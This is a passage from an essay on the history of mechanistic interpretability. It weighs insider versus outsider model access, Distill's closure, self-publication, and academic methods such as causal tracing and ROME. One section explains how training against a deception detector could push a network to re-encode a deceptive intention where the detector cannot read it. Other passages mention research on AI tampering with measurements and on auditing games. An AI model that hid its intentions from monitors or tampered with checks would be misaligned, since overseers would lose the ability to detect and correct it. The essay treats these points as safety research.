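| Causal scrubbing | Redwood | Two small transformers | Yes |
| Polytopes | Conjecture | InceptionV1 and GPT-2 | Yes |
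| Recovery of features with sparse autoencoders | Conjecture | Artificial data, then a transformer with 31 million parameters | Yes |

The 15 parameters are the ten weights that squeeze five features into two numbers, plus five constants. Nobody needs a supercomputer for that.

A university could have produced seven of the eleven results. That count slightly understates the advantage of working inside a frontier developer, because it includes Redwood and Conjecture, which had no frontier models and could only choose projects that didn't need them. Four of the seven results from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind depended at least partly on the company's own models.

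Those four needed different kinds of access. Olah gave 80,000 Hours the CLIP study as his example of work that needed a state-of-the-art model. This was true in early 2021, but OpenAI later published CLIP models that anyone could download, so a university could then have done similar work. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, a free program with a similar design that would have allowed a comparable study.

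From February 2022, anyone could download a model large enough for studying induction heads, since EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B had more parameters than the largest model that Olsson and colleagues studied. But to watch the heads form, the team also needed a set of related models with copies saved throughout training, and outsiders had no such set until EleutherAI released Pythia that December. They therefore waited less than a year, rather than the one to three years Olah had estimated for people without access.

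The new activation function is still the best argument for working inside a frontier developer. An academic group with only small models would have missed the weaker result at the largest size, so it might have published an overly optimistic conclusion.

Access to a frontier developer's work can also suggest research projects, a less direct benefit that the table doesn't show. Redwood began its interpretability work after reading Anthropic's unpublished drafts, and Anthropic's researchers built their toy models after struggling to interpret the neurons of real language models. A university could have run either project but might not have thought of it. This argument has limits, because Olah and colleagues had already described superposition in InceptionV1, a public model.

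The lack of better models did hinder Redwood after it moved away from interpretability. In 2023 it was working on ways to detect when an AI system tampers with the measurements people use to judge it. Greenblatt recalls that the available models were "just very dumb", which made the research harder because methods for catching a clever model are difficult to develop on a weak one.

### Open models and the tools to study them

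Downloading a model is only the start. Its parameters also have to fit in a computer's memory:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Many outsiders studied GPT-2, which was already three years old in 2022, partly because it needed so little memory. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, which take up half a gigabyte at 4 bytes each, so it runs on a laptop. The weights of GPT-NeoX-20B take up 40 gigabytes even at 2 bytes per parameter. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would need 350 gigabytes at the same precision, more than four of the largest research GPUs of 2022 could hold.

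They also needed software. Conjecture pointed out in November 2022 that the excellent free tools for running and training models were designed for speed and convenience, and did little to help someone read or change a model's activations. Conjecture considered this a serious barrier for students, academics and independent researchers, and mentioned Neel Nanda's EasyTransformer as a first attempt to remove it.

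Nanda started the project's public repository on 26 August 2022, according to its entry in ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, which lists it under its later name, *TransformerLens*. The library does much of what Garcon did for Anthropic's staff, but on models anyone can download. A researcher loads a model, gives it some text and gets back a labelled store of every activation. Asking for the attention pattern in one layer of GPT-2 small, for example, returns a table with a number for each of the 12 heads and each pair of positions. A ten-token sentence produces 12 × 10 × 10 = 1,200 numbers, which show how much each head attended to each token from each position. The researcher can also change activations as the model runs, as with Garcon's probes.

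The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, an early guide to the TransformerLens library, dates from when the library supported just over 40 open models. By mid-2026, it could load more than 9,000, from over 50 families. The library's documentation lists some of the research done with it, including an account of how a four-layer transformer completes the descriptions programmers write for Python functions, and Connor Kissane's partial replication of the induction heads study.

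Much of this outside research builds on work done inside frontier developers. The library draws on Garcon, and the demo notebook draws its diagrams with software based on Anthropic's PySvelte. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released a library that produces attribution graphs, which partly show the steps a model takes to reach an output. Participants in its fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, an outside group, and anyone can explore the graphs on a public website. Anthropic had developed the method on its own models, but the free version works on open models.

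An outsider in 2026 can therefore examine thousands of models in as much detail as an insider could, provided the developers have published the weights. None of these tools will work without them. An outsider can send text to a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude and study the replies, but needs the company's permission to examine the model's internals. Even open models may be released without the training data or the copies saved during training, both of which Pythia includes, and this rules out many questions about how a model learned something.

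Olah had compared this problem to one that other expensive sciences face. Nobody expects each physics laboratory to build its own particle accelerator or space telescope, because physicists have found ways to share them. He thought AI research was going through a painful change from a field like mathematics, where a doctoral student needs little equipment, to one more like these expensive sciences. But he also asked how developers could share large models safely, given the risk of misuse, which astronomers don't have to worry about with the Hubble telescope.

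### A say over what gets released

Insiders may also be able to act on what they find. Olah hoped researchers would one day understand a powerful model completely, but he told 80,000 Hours that partial understanding would also be valuable. Researchers might understand only the part of a model that would reveal whether it was being manipulative. If they couldn't do that, they might still catch some problems some of the time, which would give the developer a chance to discard a bad model and try again. Even if they missed problems in the final model, the ones they caught earlier would give people a better idea of how common such problems were.

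An outsider can help with the last of these by publishing. Discarding a model requires authority over its release, or at least the attention of someone who has that authority. There is little evidence from 2021 and 2022 that interpretability researchers had this kind of influence at any of the three companies. The main papers explain how models work, and the models they studied were mostly small or already public.

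In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt give an example of how easily a company can overlook outside work. Redwood's injury classifier had much in common with the constitutional classifiers that Anthropic later developed to catch attempts to get forbidden answers out of a model. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez whether Redwood's paper had helped, and Perez told him it hadn't been very influential. Greenblatt's impression is that Anthropic got good results from simpler methods and didn't need more elaborate ones. In that case, the paper might have had just as little influence if Anthropic's own staff had written it.

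### Competing for staff

In 2021 Redwood and Anthropic wanted to hire some of the same people. Shlegeris remembers hoping that Redwood would become the standard place for AI safety researchers to work. He says he felt at the time that Anthropic was being dishonest in various ways in how it pitched itself to candidates and presented its research, and that he had to compete with it on those terms. He now considers that foolish. He thinks Redwood should have relied on high standards of accuracy and trusted that this would attract the right people.

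This account comes from one competitor, Shlegeris, about four years after the events, and he gives no examples. It also fits poorly with his memory that Anthropic "very kindly" shared unpublished research with Redwood that same year. The account is stronger evidence about Redwood, since he is admitting a fault of his own.

People have since moved in both directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists each author's employer. By then William Saunders had gone from OpenAI to METR, and Nanda from independent research to Google DeepMind, which suggests that skills learned on one side were useful on the other. Lee Sharkey had moved from Conjecture to Apollo Research, and Jeff Wu from OpenAI to Anthropic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote Redwood's work on causal scrubbing, was at the non-profit FAR AI.

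### Who can speak freely?

Shlegeris and Greenblatt also argue that Anthropic's staff can't always say what they think. They think some employees doubt that interpretability will solve as much as the company has suggested, but keep quiet to avoid undercutting their colleagues. Greenblatt worries that Anthropic's leaders are counting on interpretability in a way that makes no sense given the field's slow progress. He says people there have talked as though interpretability would probably solve all safety problems, with everything else as a backup.

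Working inside a frontier developer may not be the whole problem, since Shlegeris thinks safety researchers at some other companies can speak more frankly than those at Anthropic. Fewer of their colleagues, he thinks, care whether the company's plans are reassuring. Anthropic's staff care a great deal, and Greenblatt believes this creates pressure to be optimistic. Both left interpretability disappointed, and their claims are second-hand. They also acknowledge that many thoughtful people at Anthropic are sincerely more hopeful than they are.

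Outsiders also face pressure to look successful, as Redwood's overly positive first report on its classifier showed. Neither Redwood nor Conjecture had a model to sell at the time, but both needed funders. The main difference is that an outsider can criticise a frontier developer without risking a job there.

### Help for capabilities research

In a post summarising the discussions of November 2022, Conjecture treats interpretability as one of the most promising routes to safety, then lists ways it could backfire, two of which involve making AI more capable. A better theory of how networks learn could help anyone who trains them, whatever their purpose. Developers could also use interpretability to debug networks by finding the circuits behind an ability and fixing what goes wrong in them.

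A team inside a frontier developer is the most likely to help in this way, because the people who could use its findings work at the same company. But once a team publishes, it hardly matters where it is based. Thomas and Eli praised Anthropic's interpretability team as probably the best placed to find a new approach, but Thomas wanted it to publish less because he thought gaining time was more important than knowing more about safety. Olah, by contrast, told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic planned to share its safety research because it wanted to help other people build safe models and not "hoard safety knowledge".

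The results from these years give little support to the fear that interpretability research was making models more powerful. The clearest attempt to redesign a model for interpretability made it perform like a considerably smaller one until the team added a correction. Interpretability could start to make models more powerful if the methods improve, since a tool that can find a fault in a large model can also help developers repair it.

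Training large models is a more obvious way for a safety-minded company to speed up AI development. Olah cited his colleague Danny Hernandez, who had found that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. One more company would make only a small difference to such a strong trend. Olah thought the company's conduct might matter more, such as whether its models were slightly smaller or slightly larger than the biggest in existence, and whether it showed them off. A flashy demonstration could persuade other companies to spend millions, while a dry technical report might not. He also argued that slowing down could do harm if it delayed systems that might help with poverty and disease.

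Greenblatt recalls that many Anthropic employees once thought the company would not advance the frontier, and that they cited this when answering sceptics. He believes Anthropic's leaders said so in private, but says they never clearly confirmed it. Redwood never had to make such a promise, because studying GPT-2 does not lead anyone to train a larger model.

### False reassurance

Conjecture's post also warned that interpretability could make people too confident. A developer might use it for "safety washing", exaggerating how safe a dangerous model is. Even an honest but inadequate explanation could mislead the public or the company's own managers. If models seemed more trustworthy, reckless users might also adopt them for purposes they had thought too risky, such as military ones.

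Part of the danger is technical. Most tools look for features as directions in a network's activations. Conjecture's work on polytopes suggested that a network might also distinguish features by the length of the activation vector. If so, someone who checked only the directions could wrongly declare the network safe.

Training a model to satisfy an interpretability tool could be worse. Suppose a network stores an intention to deceive in two numbers, and a detector reads only the first. The developers add the detector's reading to the quantity that training reduces:

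loss = task error + λ × detector reading

Here λ sets how much the detector's reading counts. If the network stores the intention as (1, 0), the detector reads 1 and adds λ to the loss. Training can remove this penalty either by getting rid of the intention or by changing how the network stores it to (0, 1), which leaves the deception intact. The detector reads 0 in both cases, so the developers can't tell which has happened.

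Thomas and Eli describe a more hopeful possibility in their account of the Alignment Research Center. Each step of training changes a model only slightly, so a good enough detector might detect a bad intention while it is still weak, and training could correct it before the model learned to hide it. Thomas was unconvinced, because training against a detector pushes the model towards whatever the detector gets wrong. The disagreement is about whether anyone can build a detector with no errors that training would exploit.

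People inside a company decide whether to train against a detector, so they need to understand the risk. They also have the strongest motive to believe a reassuring result. Outsiders are better placed to challenge such a result, but only if they have something to test. OpenAI published its explanations of GPT-2's neurons along with its code, which let other researchers show that even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

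### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test would give equally skilled teams different kinds of access and ask them to find the same fault. Researchers already run auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden problem and others look for it. Greenblatt says the ones he knows of have needed only a shallow understanding of the model, such as noticing that a particular feature is active, and that simple tools would probably have been enough. A larger trial could use models of several sizes, including a frontier one. For each model, some teams would see only its outputs, some could study an open model with a similar design, and others would have the weights and help from the people who trained it. If the teams with the open model did about as well as the insiders, the argument from access would be much weaker. If the gap grew with model size, that would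 support Olah's view that safety research needs to keep up with the frontier.

To show whether interpretability research influences releases, companies would have to report when a finding delayed or changed a release, and when one should have but didn't. A few well-documented cases in which an insider stopped a release by discovering something an outsider could not have found in time would be stronger evidence for working inside a developer than any estimate of how many months behind outsiders are.

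To test whether researchers at frontier developers are independent, those inside and outside could register their experiments before running them and publish the results whatever they find. If insiders reported failures as often as outsiders did, pressure from employers would be less of a concern. Outsiders would need to change their habits too. Greenblatt's study of "is" and "was", for example, is largely unpublished.

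## Journal review or self-publication: Distill's hiatus and what replaced it

Anthropic published its main interpretability papers of 2021 and 2022 on its own website, while Conjecture and Redwood posted much of their work on online forums. Distill, the peer-reviewed online journal that published the Circuits series, would have been the natural place for such work until July 2021, when its editors stopped taking new submissions. They did so partly because they had come to believe most papers didn't need a journal.

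### A journal for interactive papers

Shan Carter and Chris Olah, then both at Google Brain, launched Distill on 20 March 2017 with backing from Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research, the research arm of a startup investor. Carter and Olah (2017) wrote on Google's research blog that machine learning had plenty of journals and conferences but none devoted to interactive explanations, so people who made them got little academic credit. Brockman and Karpathy (2017) described OpenAI's support as fairly light, with Karpathy joining the steering committee and Brockman helping to fund a prize for clear writing. The editors were unpaid volunteers with full-time research jobs.

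A Distill article was a web page that readers could experiment with. One early example let them feed handwriting to a network and watch its activations change. Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, hoped that readers would eventually be able to alter a model and test their own hypotheses without leaving the article. Some articles linked to code that ran in the browser. Distill (2018) reported that more than 6,000 people had opened it by August 2018. They were only about 3 per cent of those articles' viewers, but it is rare for thousands of readers to run an experiment from a technical paper.

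This format suited interpretability particularly well because readers could look through pictures of all the neurons a researcher had studied, even if there were hundreds. A printed paper has room for only a few, and readers may suspect that these are the tidiest. The journal also gave authors at different institutions somewhere neutral to publish together. Distill warned that outside contributors might get less credit if a paper appeared on someone's personal website. This mattered for the Circuits series, which had contributors from several organisations.

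Reviewers posted their comments on GitHub, and Distill made the reviews public when it published the article. The editors' first assessment and the peer review together took one to four months. After publication, readers could raise problems, and the editors might show a serious one in the margin if the authors didn't address it.

By August 2018 Distill had published only 12 papers, but they had attracted over a million readers and an average of 23 citations each.

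Distill had also attracted suspicion. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, examined its first ten articles for *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher*, which ran in The Scholarly Kitchen in June 2018. He counted 26 author credits. Google employees held 21 of them, and 12 belonged to people who edited the journal, including one who became an editor after his paper came out. Google also owned the web address, although Carter and Olah called Distill independent. Anderson was tempted to dismiss it as a "corporate vanity journal". When a reader replied that IBM and Bell Labs had run journals too, he answered that those had carried the company's name.

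Anderson's figures show that a small group of colleagues wrote and edited much of the journal. This is a good reason to want independent reviewers, but it doesn't show that the reviewing was poor, and Anderson didn't identify any errors in the articles. Two months later, Distill introduced a formal procedure for appointing an outside editor whenever one of its own editors had a conflict of interest.

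### Why the editors stopped

Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus on 2 July 2021 and warned that it might become indefinite, which it did. Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the statement, which is unusually frank about the journal's failings.

Distill's editors were burnt out. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, redesigning diagrams and improving the writing. This help often came too late because the authors had already settled the article's basic structure. In 2018 the editors had estimated 20 to 80 hours for this kind of mentoring. They had also fallen behind with their prize that year, after receiving 59 entries, some of them whole lecture series.

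Mentoring also conflicted with judging. An editor might champion an article for weeks and then have to decide whether to reject it. Some authors offered co-authorship to editors who had helped them a lot. This would have been fair recognition of the editors' work, but a co-author can't judge the paper impartially.

Critics also saw articles by Distill's own editors as a sign of corruption. The editors were among the few researchers with both the scientific and the design skills for a Distill article, but the journal responded to the criticism by turning down several of their pieces that it believed were valuable to readers.

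The editors no longer thought the journal had changed how universities and employers judged unusual work, a benefit that might have made these burdens bearable. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. They had also decided that the main obstacle for authors was the effort an interactive article required, not the lack of a venue.

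Distill's editors thought most papers should be self-published. Self-publishing was quicker and let authors use any format. Authors could also ask colleagues for comments, which the editors believed were often more useful than a referee's report. In formal review, authors care most about the result but have little control over the process, while overworked referees have no reason to hurry.

Most of these reasons concern how Distill was run, and a journal with paid editors and no mentoring might have avoided several of them. But the editors had already removed the mentoring policy in 2018, and in 2021 they reported that every article still needed a lot of work and that reviews had become slower.

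There is no good evidence that Anthropic's founding caused the hiatus. Anthropic had announced its first funding five weeks earlier, and Olah, a founder of both organisations, may well have had less time for Distill. But the statement doesn't mention Anthropic, and the editors had complained about their workload and conflicting roles nearly three years before, when Olah and Carter had no such company to run. Cammarata, who helped draft the statement, was still at OpenAI.

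Anthropic's researchers wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that they would previously have submitted their work to Distill, so they weren't trying to avoid peer review either.

### Anthropic's own website

The Thread opened in December 2021 with a paper, a set of exercises, some videos and two pieces about software. By March 2024 it had 20 items. Its researchers were copying David Ha, who had used Distill's free template to publish the study "World Models" on its own website.

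Unlike Ha's sites, the Thread belongs to an institution, Anthropic. Distill's editors had recommended single-paper websites because they were independent of any institution, and had warned that outside authors might be reluctant to publish on one organisation's site. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard still co-wrote the Thread's toy-models paper, but as a well-known professor he needed credit less than a student would.

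The site keeps its rougher work apart from its papers. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos* come with a warning that errors are "very possible". Since May 2023 the team has published collections of preliminary findings, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Some of the findings are minor and would never have become papers. The updates give early results an outlet that Distill never provided, although its editors worried in 2018 that their high standards were discouraging people from sharing such work.

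The papers make full use of the format. For example, Bricken and colleagues provide a browser for all the features they extracted from a small language model, so readers don't have to rely on the examples in the text.

Anthropic also borrowed the idea of published comments from Distill. Outside researchers contribute a few paragraphs at the end of a paper, and the authors may reply. The authors choose whom to invite, and for the toy-models paper they invited people who had already discussed the early results with them. Unlike a referee, a commenter can't hold up publication until the authors fix a mistake.

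### Forums and unpublished work

Conjecture and Redwood relied more on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, and the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment researchers. The Alignment Forum's builders believed that two decades earlier, a field like theirs would have started a journal or conference. They chose a forum because they thought online discussion could provide faster and more thorough peer review.

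Forum discussion was certainly faster than journal review. Readers could question the polytope theory as soon as Conjecture posted it, and the researchers answered them in public. Researchers who self-published papers also discussed them on the forums. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, an Anthropic paper about how networks memorise their training data, one author cited an extension by Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher. Jermyn had repeated some of the training examples and found that a network could hold features for individual examples alongside features that generalised.

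Whether the review was more thorough depended on who happened to read the post. *An Alignment Journal*, written in 2026 by the people planning a new journal, says that a few papers on the forums attract deep scrutiny, while the rest often get no expert review. It adds that experts receive little academic reward for such reviews.

Some work was never published. Conjecture kept research private by default, and Redwood left most of its study of "is" and "was" unpublished. Disappointing results are the easiest to leave unpublished, so readers who see only the published work may think the methods are more successful than they are. Forums make failures easier to report. Redwood could post the correction about its injury classifier without having to convince an editor that it was interesting enough.

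### What outside readers found

Anthropic's toy-models paper is the best example of informal review. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood each independently reproduced some of its main results, working from an early draft instead of Anthropic's code. Three organisations rarely repeat a paper's experiments before it is published, and two of the three were Anthropic's competitors.

They also added to it. Elhage and colleagues had described how a network can store two features in one number with opposite signs, which works well if the features rarely occur together. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the smallest version of the problem exactly and found another solution that the authors had missed. When both features are important and usually present, the network may give them the same sign:

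h = (x₁ + x₂) / √2

It then recovers each feature as h / √2, the average of the two. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.6, the network recovers 0.7 for both, an error of 0.1 each. With opposite signs, h would be 0.2, and the network would recover 0.2 and 0, an error of 0.6 each. But if x₂ is absent, the averaging network recovers 0.4 for both, whereas the opposite-sign network recovers both correctly.

Redwood's Kshitij Sachan found that the results also depended on the network's activation function. The authors said this work significantly advanced their understanding of when superposition appears.

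One comment on the induction-heads paper measured how much the explanation left out. Adam Scherlis of Redwood replaced the attention pattern of the first head in the circuit with one that looked only at the previous word. This recovered 99 per cent of the performance the model lost when he removed the head. A simple version of the induction head recovered only about 65 per cent, and letting it match two-word phrases as well as single words raised this to about 75 per cent. The basic account was therefore right, but about a quarter of the induction head's contribution remained unexplained.

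Sometimes a blog post corrected the interpretation of a formal study. Wattenberg and others had trained a small transformer on moves from the board game Othello. A probe with an extra layer could read the state of the board from its activations, but a linear probe like those in the chess study could not. This seemed to be evidence against the idea that features are directions. Olah suggested that the network might be using different features from those the researchers had looked for. Neel Nanda, then working independently, had the same idea and tested it. He found that the network recorded whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it was black or white, and that a linear probe could read this easily. When he changed the activations along these directions, the model made legal moves for the altered board.

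This is unusually good evidence, because Olah had made his prediction when the available results pointed the other way.

Anthropic credits no outside reader with finding the most serious known error in its first paper, the faulty diagram produced by its own software, though it thanks readers by name for finding typos and broken links. A journal's referees might easily have missed the error too, since they would have had to check the code to find it.

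The invited comments mostly confirmed or extended the papers. Tougher criticism tended to come from people the authors hadn't chosen, such as the researchers who tested OpenAI's explanations of neurons. Outsiders have continued to check newer methods. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* takes a method that Anthropic published on its site in 2025 and applies it to GPT-2 small. In the task it studies, the model has to complete a range of years with a later date. Other researchers had already worked out part of the mechanism, so Goodfire could compare its results with theirs.

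### What self-publication gives up

The editors who closed Distill acknowledged that referees can filter out papers that aren't worth reading, advise junior researchers and force rival groups to answer each other's criticisms. Reviewers may also treat a paper more fairly if they don't know who wrote it. But the editors doubted that journals were the best way to get these benefits. They argued that most papers are read only by the handful of researchers who would be asked to referee them, so it would be better to concentrate on reviewing important or controversial work. They had seen reviewers put far more effort into public discussion articles than into routine reports.

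That argument is convincing for a paper like *Toy Models of Superposition*, which leading researchers wanted to read anyway, but much weaker for a paper by an unknown student. Olah could send a draft to specialists at several companies and expect replies, while a student may have nobody to send one to. A journal editor at least has to find reviewers for papers that pass the first assessment.

The loss of academic credit also affects some researchers more than others. Jermyn was working independently when he commented on the toy-models paper, and by October 2023 he was a core contributor to Anthropic's study of sparse autoencoders. His informal work evidently didn't stop a company from hiring him. This fits the Distill editors' belief that open-minded institutions judge the work itself, but a university committee may still want refereed publications.

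It is harder to judge whether self-publication makes researchers more candid. On their own sites and forums, they can admit doubts that they might hide from a referee looking for reasons to reject a paper. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda recorded a three-hour discussion of the team's first paper, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and made clear that his former colleagues might disagree with any of it. No journal would publish such a recording, but it may be more useful to a newcomer than another polished article. However, a company that controls its own website can choose which of its doubts to publish.

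### Publishing in 2025 and 2026

The field now uses both peer review and self-publication, often for the same work. Anthropic still publishes on its own site. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), released there in July 2025, is an informal note on a side effect of superposition that makes it hard to trace circuits across a whole model. On 6 July 2026, the Transformer Circuits Thread added a full paper on which of Claude's internal representations the model can report on and reason with.

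Conference workshops have also grown quickly. The big machine-learning conferences host these one- or two-day meetings on particular subjects, usually with lighter reviewing than the main programme. ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024, and a second at NeurIPS in 2025 drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026. The organisers planned to debate whether the field should pursue a full understanding of networks or settle for more practical aims.

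The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) called for papers of four or nine pages and welcomed work already under review for the main conference, so researchers could get an early response without giving up a more prestigious publication. The organisers also asked people who had written a paper on the subject to review, so reviewers and submitters came largely from the same community.

Interpretability researchers also have older and more specialised venues. One is BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the internal workings of language models. Its *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for 2025, including one on a new benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The computer-vision conference CVPR also had an interpretability workshop that year, and CVPR's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025) lists the papers in its formal proceedings. The planners of the alignment journal complain that workshops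 are expensive to attend, filter papers poorly and don't provide formal publications, though the CVPR workshop did provide them.

Their own proposal, *An Alignment Journal*, tries to fix the problems that wore out Distill's editors. They plan to pay reviewers, name them, and have them write an abstract that sets out what a paper contributes. They also want to automate some of the work. Payment would address burnout, and the published abstract would give reviewers visible credit without making them co-authors. The journal was still in preparation when they announced the plan, so it remains to be seen whether experts will review carefully for the money offered.

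### Which system catches more errors?

Nobody has shown that refereed interpretability papers contain fewer mistakes than self-published ones. Counting corrections wouldn't settle the question because it would make refereed papers look better. Readers usually never hear about a mistake that a referee finds before publication, while a mistake that a reader finds on a public website leaves a record.

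A fairer test would take a random sample of papers from each system, match them by subject and date, and pay independent teams to rerun the experiments. The teams would need the code and models, and wouldn't see earlier reviews or comments. Researchers could then compare the errors the teams found with those that referees or public commenters had caught.

Suppose referees had found eight errors in a set of drafts, and the teams, given the same drafts, found 12, four of which were also on the referees' list. The teams would have caught half of the referees' errors. If they caught half of all the errors, the total would be

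12 / 0.5 = 24

and the referees would have caught a third of them. The same calculation for invited comments or a forum discussion would allow a direct comparison. It would be only a rough guide, because referees may be good at spotting unsupported claims while people who rerun experiments are better at finding faulty code. If the two groups find different kinds of error, the estimated total will be too high.

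Distill would be a good place to start because its reviews are public and GitHub keeps earlier versions of many of its articles. Most journals and conferences would first have to make such records public.

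## Company teams and university researchers

In November 2022, Conjecture noted that most mechanistic interpretability research was happening outside universities. Its summary of the field drew on people at five organisations, all of them companies or non-profits. This suggests that a few organisations dominated efforts to reverse-engineer networks for safety. A much larger academic field was studying the insides of language models at the same time, so this dominance did not extend to interpretability as a whole.

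In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace that field back to about 2016. It began in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. Its researchers looked for grammar in models' activations, studied attention patterns and worked out what single neurons responded to. In 2018 they started the BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

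Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who helped write a 2022 survey of methods for examining networks, said that only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits and that safety researchers had done a significant part of the work in only four. This is a rough measure, since it reflects the variety of methods rather than the number of people, but it suggests that the safety teams covered a small part of the subject.

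### Where a language model keeps its facts

The Anthropic team's first account of transformers and the Redwood researchers' GPT-2 circuit both left out the layers of neurons known as feed-forward layers. Mor Geva and colleagues had observed in 2021 that such a layer can act as a memory that pairs keys with values.

A feed-forward layer has two tables of weights. In the first, each neuron has a list of weights, its key, and the neuron's activation is high when the input matches the key. In the second, each neuron has another list of numbers, its value. The layer multiplies each value by the neuron's activation and adds up the results:

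output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Suppose the first neuron's value is (3, 1) and the second's is (0, 2). An input that matches only the first key might give activations of 2 and 0. The output is then (6, 2), so the layer has in effect looked up the first key's value and doubled it.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues combined this idea with a way to find the layers that matter for a particular fact. Kevin Meng was at MIT and David Bau at Northeastern University. Their co-author Yonatan Belinkov, of the Technion in Israel, was a founder of BlackboxNLP. The team mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as the version of GPT-2 that Redwood used.

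Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. **Restored run.** They keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one position in the text.

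If "Seattle" becomes more likely in the third run, the restored activation helps the model recall the fact. The researchers measured its effect as

indirect effect = probability of "Seattle" with the activation restored − probability without it

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. At that position, restoring a neuron layer's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

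Surprisingly, activations mattered as soon as the model had read "Space Needle," and not only just before the prediction, where they are bound to matter. Meng and colleagues proposed that neuron layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as soon as the model reads its name, and that attention heads later carry the information to the end of the sentence.

To test this, they tried to change a fact by changing the weights, using a technique they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats a layer's second table of weights, W, as a memory that returns Wk when it receives the key k. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers need the landmark's key to return a new value, v. In the simplest case, the edit is

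new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. Suppose W returns every key unchanged, the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 1). After the edit, (1, 0) returns (0, 1), as intended, and the unrelated key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). But (0.6, 0.8), which partly resembles the Space Needle's key, used to return (0.6, 0.8) and now returns (0, 1.4). An edit can therefore spill over onto similar subjects. ROME limits the damage by using statistics from Wikipedia text to steer the change away from keys the model often uses.

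Meng and colleagues compiled 21,919 false statements to test such edits and used 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL. They checked whether the edited model preferred the new answer, whether it still did when they reworded the prompt, and whether it kept the right answer for similar subjects:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it after rewording | Right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
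| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method to do well on all three. After the team inserted the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model's text credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but its output about another physicist's field did not change. Fifteen volunteers also found text produced after ROME edits more consistent with the new fact, though somewhat less fluent, than text produced after the limited form of fine-tuning.

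Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. It changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model edited to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

The edits worked best in the middle layers and at the end of the subject's name, roughly where causal tracing had indicated. This supports the team's account, but less strongly than it might seem, because the team also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, not that the model originally stored it there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between locating facts and editing them. Some later users have skipped causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for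 example, used ROME at a default layer to edit moral judgements in GPT-2 XL.

### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford studied the more general question of when an explanation of a network is correct. Under their approach, causal abstraction, a simple program explains a network if changing a step in the program has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, they used an early version of this approach in 2020 on transformers that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

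Researchers test an explanation of a network with interchange interventions, which copy an activation from one input into the network's run on another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then the third. The first sum is 3 for the input (1, 2, 3) and 9 for (4, 5, 6). The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation that supposedly holds the first sum with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the explanation is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. If it still answers 6, the explanation is wrong about that activation.

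*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) swapped activations in trained language models and compared the models with a small program based on formal rules of inference. Geiger and his co-authors focused on swaps that changed the answer, since these show that the activation has a causal effect. There were too many possible matches between program and network to test them all, so a researcher could miss a structure that was there. In December 2021, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* proposed training a network to respond to swaps as a chosen program would. Six months later, Anthropic's researchers published work that tried to make models more interpretable by changing the activation function.

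### Casper's charge

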